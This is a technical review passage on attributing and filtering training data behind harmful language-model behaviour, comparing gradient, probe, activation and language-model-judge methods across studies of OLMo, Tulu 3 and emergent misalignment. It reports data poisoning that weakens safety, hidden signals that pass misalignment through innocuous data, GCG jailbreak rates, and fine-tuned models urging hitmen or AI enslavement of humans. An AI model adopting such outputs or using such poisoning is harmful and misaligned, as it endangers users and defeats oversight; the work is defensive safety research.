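### Behaviour that doesn't come from a few examples

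Planted data is a favourable case for any filter, because the researchers know that a small group of examples caused the behaviour. In ordinary training, there may be no such group.

The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a series of failed attempts to change the behaviour of OLMo, an open language model, by filtering its public training data. For most of the behaviours it covers, removing the data that attribution methods picked out worked no better than removing data at random. One behaviour was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the fine-tuning documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10 per cent of the documents did not make the behaviour any less common.

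The post's explanation is that many behaviours of a typical assistant don't depend on particular documents. Fine-tuning OLMo on coding problems alone also produced a liberal lean and a tendency to present both sides of an issue, neither of which has much to do with coding. If almost any fine-tuning data can bring out a behaviour, removing the most similar tenth will leave plenty of data that has the same effect, even if the influence scores are perfectly accurate.

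These were mostly harmless habits, and harmful behaviour might depend on fewer examples. But the same post also tests data that causes broad misbehaviour, mixed with harmless data. A language model asked to judge the examples was best at finding the bad data, followed by a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activations.

Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* applies a similar idea to harmful answers from OLMo 2 7B. It represents the change in the model's behaviour and each training example as activation vectors, and matches them by cosine similarity. Goodfire then edited the dataset and retrained the model to check that the examples it had found helped cause the behaviour. This is a more realistic test than planting examples, and gradient methods need to pass it too.

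*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies gradient filtering at a similar scale. It searches Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, for harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety. The targets are 43,469 prompts with unsafe answers from another dataset, SafeRLHF. The method removes the 20 per cent of Tulu 3 most similar to these targets, or about 188,000 examples, and trains on the rest. Removing so many makes it less likely that a few missed examples will cancel the benefit of filtering. It also makes it more important to compare the result with removing the same number at random, because losing a fifth of the data could change the model's behaviour whichever examples are removed.

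### Choosing and combining targets

Averaging thousands of targets into one vector can hide the differences between kinds of harm. Suppose the targets fall into 16 equally common kinds whose gradients are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. A training example that exactly matches one kind has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ with the average, while an example that slightly resembles all 16, perhaps because it has the same format, can have a cosine of 1. *Follow the Gradient* therefore groups the targets into clusters and compares each training example with the centre of each cluster. If each example's score is its highest cosine with any centre, the exact match scores 1 and the example that resembles all 16 scores 0.25.

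*What's in Your "Safe" Data?* also uses harmless examples as a reference, and prioritizes training data that is close to harmful examples and far from harmless ones. After fine-tuning on 100 apparently harmless examples chosen this way, a model complied with more than 70 per cent of the harmful requests tested. So similarity can identify data that affects safety, at least when researchers add the data rather than remove it.

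Such a reference might also reduce the confusion between harmful answers and refusals. Subtracting similarity to ordinary chats won't help, because refusals are also unlike ordinary chats. If the harmless examples are instead refusals to dangerous requests, the subtraction should remove what they share with harmful answers, including the subject and form of the prompt, and leave the difference between helping and refusing. *DATE-LM* already contains the data to test this, as long as the researchers hold back some refusals as references.

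### Layers, averaging and other representations

The gradient scores in *DATE-LM* use all layers at once and average each training example's scores over the targets. Vitel and Chhabra's experiments with wrong labels suggest that both choices could have made the results worse. Voting helped DataInf and the dot product in Mistral but mostly hurt the cosine, so a few very large scores may be part of the reason Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC did so badly here. Voting seems unlikely to fix the trouble LESS and Grad-Cos have with refusals.

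Choosing better layers might improve the cosine more. If later layers depend more on whether the answer helps or refuses, and earlier ones more on shared words, a detector that uses only certain layers could separate refusals from harmful answers even when the full gradient can't. But results in *DATE-LM* vary so much between collections that a layer chosen on one might fail on another. With Llama-3.1-8B in the harder setting, LESS scored 0.744 on XSTest-Response and 0.114 on JailbreakBench.

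Other researchers use alternatives to parameter gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) criticises parameter gradients as noisy and compute-intensive, and instead uses a model's activations and their gradients to trace harmful content and planted triggers. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) filters fine-tuning data using representations from selected layers. Both approaches still need good targets. In *DATE-LM*, the cosine score for Llama-3.1-8B's hidden activations fell from 0.989 to 0.585 when refusals were added to the data, a larger drop than any gradient score had on that model.

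## Are the flagged training examples harmful or influential?

Training examples that a person would call harmful don't always make the model behave worse. A blatantly harmful answer may add nothing to what the model learned from a hundred similar ones, and an answer that looks harmless may change the model a great deal. Moderation classifiers detect harmful content, while gradient scores are supposed to measure the effect on the model. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between passages that state a fact and passages that change the model's answer.

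### Emergent misalignment

The difference is easiest to study in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security holes. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended hiring a hitman and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 in the same way, the rate was about 50 per cent.

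The same training content can have different effects depending on the request it answers. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for security holes, for purposes such as teaching, the model did not become broadly misaligned. A filter applied only to the code would give the same result for both datasets.

Some data causes misalignment without containing anything visibly harmful. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned. Filtering also failed in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), where a student model learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance on the student's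 own answers. Discarding the 15 to 20 per cent of answers that looked misaligned or incoherent made no real difference. With Llama, the misalignment rate was 39.6 per cent with the filter and 39.3 per cent without it.

### Scoring bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether examples that all look harmful contribute equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B separately on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil, and repeated each question ten times. Another model graded the answers from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9, and any answer below 3 counted as misaligned.

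To score the training examples, they needed a query gradient that represented misalignment in general, not one particular answer. Let $p_\theta(r)$ be the probability that the model gives the answer $r$ to a question, $s(r)$ the answer's grade and $\bar s$ the average grade. The gradient of the expected grade is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_r p_\theta(r)\,s(r) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta}\big[(s(r) - \bar s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r)\big]$$

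With only ten answers per question, subtracting $\bar s$ removes much of the noise. It doesn't change the expectation, because the gradients of a model's own answers average to zero. Good and bad answers get opposite signs, so whatever they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels out. This may be why a model's own answers worked here even though they were poor targets in *DATE-LM*.

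Paulo and colleagues compared this query with each training example's gradient over the LoRA adapter, using either cosine similarity at the end of training or an influence function with EK-FAC. An example counts as influential if training on it is expected to make the model's answers worse. The results were similar when they built the query from only half of the evaluation questions, which suggests that taking it from those questions didn't make the test too easy.

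They then removed 20 per cent of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition (four random initialisations, each with three orderings of the data). For comparison, they also ranked the examples using the moderation classifier WildGuard, by its confidence that each was harmful. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
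| None, or a random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | 47% |

WildGuard classified all the examples as unsafe, so removing everything it flagged would have left no data. The gradient scores showed differences among these examples. Cosine similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC on all three datasets, so curvature correction added little.

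Removing the least influential examples had about twice the effect of removing the most influential ones. One of the least influential answers gives reasonable advice: it tells a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation and practise pitches with friends. One of the most influential tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. The milder answers may limit misalignment by showing the model behaving almost normally, which could explain why removing them had the larger effect.

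When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the misalignment rate mostly rose with the influence score, including in the middle of the ranking. The most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below.

However, examples with low influence can still be harmful. Training on 5 per cent of the data, or 295 examples, gave a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent with one selection and about 20 per cent with another. Even the lower rate is far above the original model's, which was below 5 per cent. Training on the least influential fifth also taught the model less of the bad career advice itself, and the rate of bad advice fell from about 95 per cent to just under 80. The scores therefore partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task.

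Training on only 1 per cent of the dataset (59 examples) caused little misalignment, but this may have more to do with the training schedule than the data. At 16 examples per step, training ended after four steps, while the learning rate normally takes ten steps to reach its maximum. When the researchers repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1 per cent produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, and the least influential 1 per cent produced very little.

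*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found a similar limit with harmless instruction data. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did less damage than fine-tuning on 100 random ones, but attacks on the resulting models still succeeded more than 52 per cent of the time.

### Finding bad advice and reducing misalignment

A classifier should have an advantage when the data contains both good and bad examples, so Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. The researchers call the methods equally effective in one place and EK-FAC better in another. Their appendix puts EK-FAC only slightly ahead, so the result is best treated as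 close to a tie.

A method with a lower AUC can still be the better filter, because AUC ignores differences in how much misalignment each bad example contributes. Suppose a dataset has 100 good examples and 100 bad ones. Half the bad ones contribute 3 units of misalignment each and the other half contribute 1 each, for a total of 200. If a classifier separates good from bad perfectly but doesn't distinguish strong bad examples from weak ones, removing 40 bad examples eliminates 80 units on average. An influence score that removes 38 strong examples and two good ones eliminates 114. In the actual experiment, 96 per cent of the examples at either end of EK-FAC's ranking were on the correct side, compared with all of WildGuard's.

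EK-FAC did much worse in a test in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. The activation method in the table compares how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on a training example with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour.

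| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The number of bad examples removed again did not reliably predict how much misalignment remained. EK-FAC removed 191 more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. This time, though, the gradient score removed the less important examples.

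The amount of data removed may explain part of the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a mixture that was half bad, so no method could remove more than two-fifths of the bad advice, and it mattered which examples were removed. The financial test removed as many examples as there were bad ones, so an accurate judge could remove nearly all the bad ones. EK-FAC left 1,751 bad examples, which is probably enough to misalign a model if a few hundred examples of bad career advice were enough. The choice of query may also matter, since Paulo and colleagues contrasted good answers with bad ones.

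### What makes an example influential

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some bad advice is more influential. Ranking examples by loss or length gave little or no control over misalignment, so influence scores don't simply reflect unusually difficult or long examples. They also had a language model rate how wrong, potentially harmful, subtle and confident each example was, and how vulnerable the user was. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

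A judge might do better with more specific instructions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tells a language-model classifier which signals in the data predict misalignment, then uses it to filter the data. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data, compared with 0.12 with an ordinary classifier and 0.13 without filtering. But it rose by 0.21 after training on half the data, meant as a control for dataset size. If using less data can change the result that much, the differences of 0.03 and 0.04 are weak evidence that this filtering helps.

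### Different models, different examples

A training example's influence can depend on which model is trained on it, even though any harmful content in it stays the same. Paulo and colleagues compared influence rankings of the car advice across different models, and most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement between models.

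Retraining confirmed that the differences between models' influence scores matter. All the models tested became misaligned. Removing examples that had high influence scores for another model usually reduced the misalignment, but generally by less than removing examples chosen with the model's own scores. Scores did not clearly agree more between models from the same family than between models from different families. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, using scores from a model of a different size was sometimes only half as effective as using the model's own.

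*Follow the Gradient* found an even sharper difference with insecure code. The researchers compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of misaligned answers from models already fine-tuned on the insecure ones. Gradient similarity ranked insecure examples above secure ones with an AUC of 0.865 in Mistral and 0.604 in Qwen. When the researchers used each model's answers with the other model, Mistral's AUC fell only to 0.832, but Qwen's fell to 0.247, meaning that secure code usually scored higher.

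Before fine-tuning, the AUCs were 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, both close to chance. The researchers conclude that the connection appears only once a model has become misaligned. A simpler explanation may be that the scores partly depend on which examples a model has already seen, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones. Fine-tuning a model on the secure code and repeating the comparison would test this. If secure code then scored higher, the scores would reflect familiarity rather than a link between insecure code and broader harm.

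### Removing data that looks harmless

The same researchers had more success transferring scores between models when they filtered Tulu 3. They computed the gradients with a small, 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept 80 per cent of the data and trained three larger models on it. They then attacked these models with GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7 to 37 per cent for Qwen, from 38 to 30 for Llama and from 48 to 41 for Olmo. Filtering by gradient also did better than removing examples at random for all three models.

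Many of the removed examples had no obvious connection to safety. In one mathematics collection, the removed examples were more likely to contain error messages from failed Python code. In another, they were more often word problems solved step by step in prose. *Follow the Gradient* suggests that direct, compliant answers may reinforce a model's habit of complying, but does not claim to show this. Removing only the examples with Python errors and retraining would be a direct test.

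The filter also removed 39 per cent of WildJailbreak, a safety collection within Tulu 3, and one of the removed examples was a plain refusal. The filter may therefore have confused refusals with harmful answers, as happened in *DATE-LM*, even though it improved safety overall. Losing too many refusals could explain why removing more data stopped helping. The table gives the success rates of GCG attacks on the Llama model, averaged over three training runs.

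| Share removed | By gradient | By language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

The gradient filter's large lead when each filter removed 20 per cent of the data overstates its advantage over a judge that reads the content. The judge gave each example a whole number from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. It removed between 15.4 and 15.7 per cent of each of seven very different collections, including mathematics, code and tables. Such similar rates would be expected if nearly all the examples in those collections had the same score and the ones removed were picked at random. If so, the judge's scores singled out only about 5 per cent of Tulu 3, and most of its 20 per cent cut was random. When each filter removed 5 per cent, their results differed by 1.3 points, less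 than the standard error of either.

### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

An influence score for one harmful answer can reflect the answer's wording as well as its harmfulness. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The influence function linked this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

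Their method replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of a concept. A concept is a direction $v$ among the activations of one layer, such as a direction associated with "evil" answers. If $a(q)$ is the list of activations on a query $q$, the concept's strength is $f_v(q) = v \cdot a(q)$, and the score is

$$\text{CI}(q, z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

With this sign convention, a positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would strengthen the concept. For the revenge answer, the score flagged training examples about conspiracy theories, crime and the history of slavery. These look more relevant, but only retraining can show whether they had more effect.

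Kowal and colleagues ran that test with four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned: political opinions, medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with deliberate mistakes. Removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the "evil" score of Qwen2.5-7B more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. With insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small, highly ranked subset gave about 10. When the trait was sycophancy, however, a method that needs less compute than Concept Influence did best on the opinions and medical advice.

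The cheaper methods come from simplifying the formula. Ignoring the curvature and using the chain rule gives

$$-v^\top J_q J_z^\top\, \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

where $J_q$ and $J_z$ contain the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. Replacing $J_q J_z^\top$ with the identity matrix leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a \ell(z)$, which measures whether shifting the activations along $v$ would lower the loss on $z$. Projection Difference then replaces the gradient with a difference in activations, between the training answer and the answer the model would have given. Vector Filter uses only the activations on the training answer.

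Kowal and colleagues call these methods first-order approximations, but the last steps are closer to analogies than derivations. The product $J_q J_z^\top$ describes how training on $z$ carries over to $q$, so removing it assumes that every example affects every query in the same way. This may be why these methods were unreliable when the training data was far from the behaviour being tested. For example, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the mathematics problems.

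Vector Filter measures content, because it gives a high score to any text that strongly activates the concept, even if the model would have written the same thing without training. It is also fast, scoring 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for Projection Difference and 1,170 for Concept Influence, not counting the time needed to prepare the Hessian.

Vector Filter also did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2 to 3 per cent of them toxic. Training on the whole dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of that difference in evil scores may have come from training on less data, since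 the evil score rose with the amount of data, so the relevant comparison is with a random 5 per cent.

### Attribution without parameter gradients

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire used a method without parameter gradients to study a harmful behaviour that arose when OLMo 2 7B was trained on pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. After this training, the model still refused most harmful requests but often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

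Their probe is the average difference, over 150 prompts, between the old model's activations on the new model's harmful answers and its activations on its own refusals. For each training pair, they subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, then take the cosine similarity between the result and the probe. The subtraction removes much of what the two answers share, as in Paulo and colleagues' query.

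Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe scored highest, about 8 per cent of the data, and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. LESS and a language-model judge achieved smaller reductions, although both did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed. The top pairs were often visibly wrong, with an accepted answer that complied and a rejected one that refused. Swapping the labels instead of removing the pairs reduced the behaviour by 78 per cent, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics.

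The largest reduction, 84 per cent, came from removing every pair that involved any of four of the 20 language models that wrote the answers. This probably removed much more data, since it would have taken out about 37 per cent of the pairs if all 20 models had written equally many answers.

Scoring the data with the probe took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for LESS. But building the probe required finding prompts that reliably produced the behaviour. For each of 8,000 candidate prompts, the researchers generated 100 answers from each of the two models with the formatting instruction and 100 without it, or 3.2 million answers in total. The 150 prompts used for the probe were also the targets for LESS, so the gradient method needed this search too, while the language-model judge did not.
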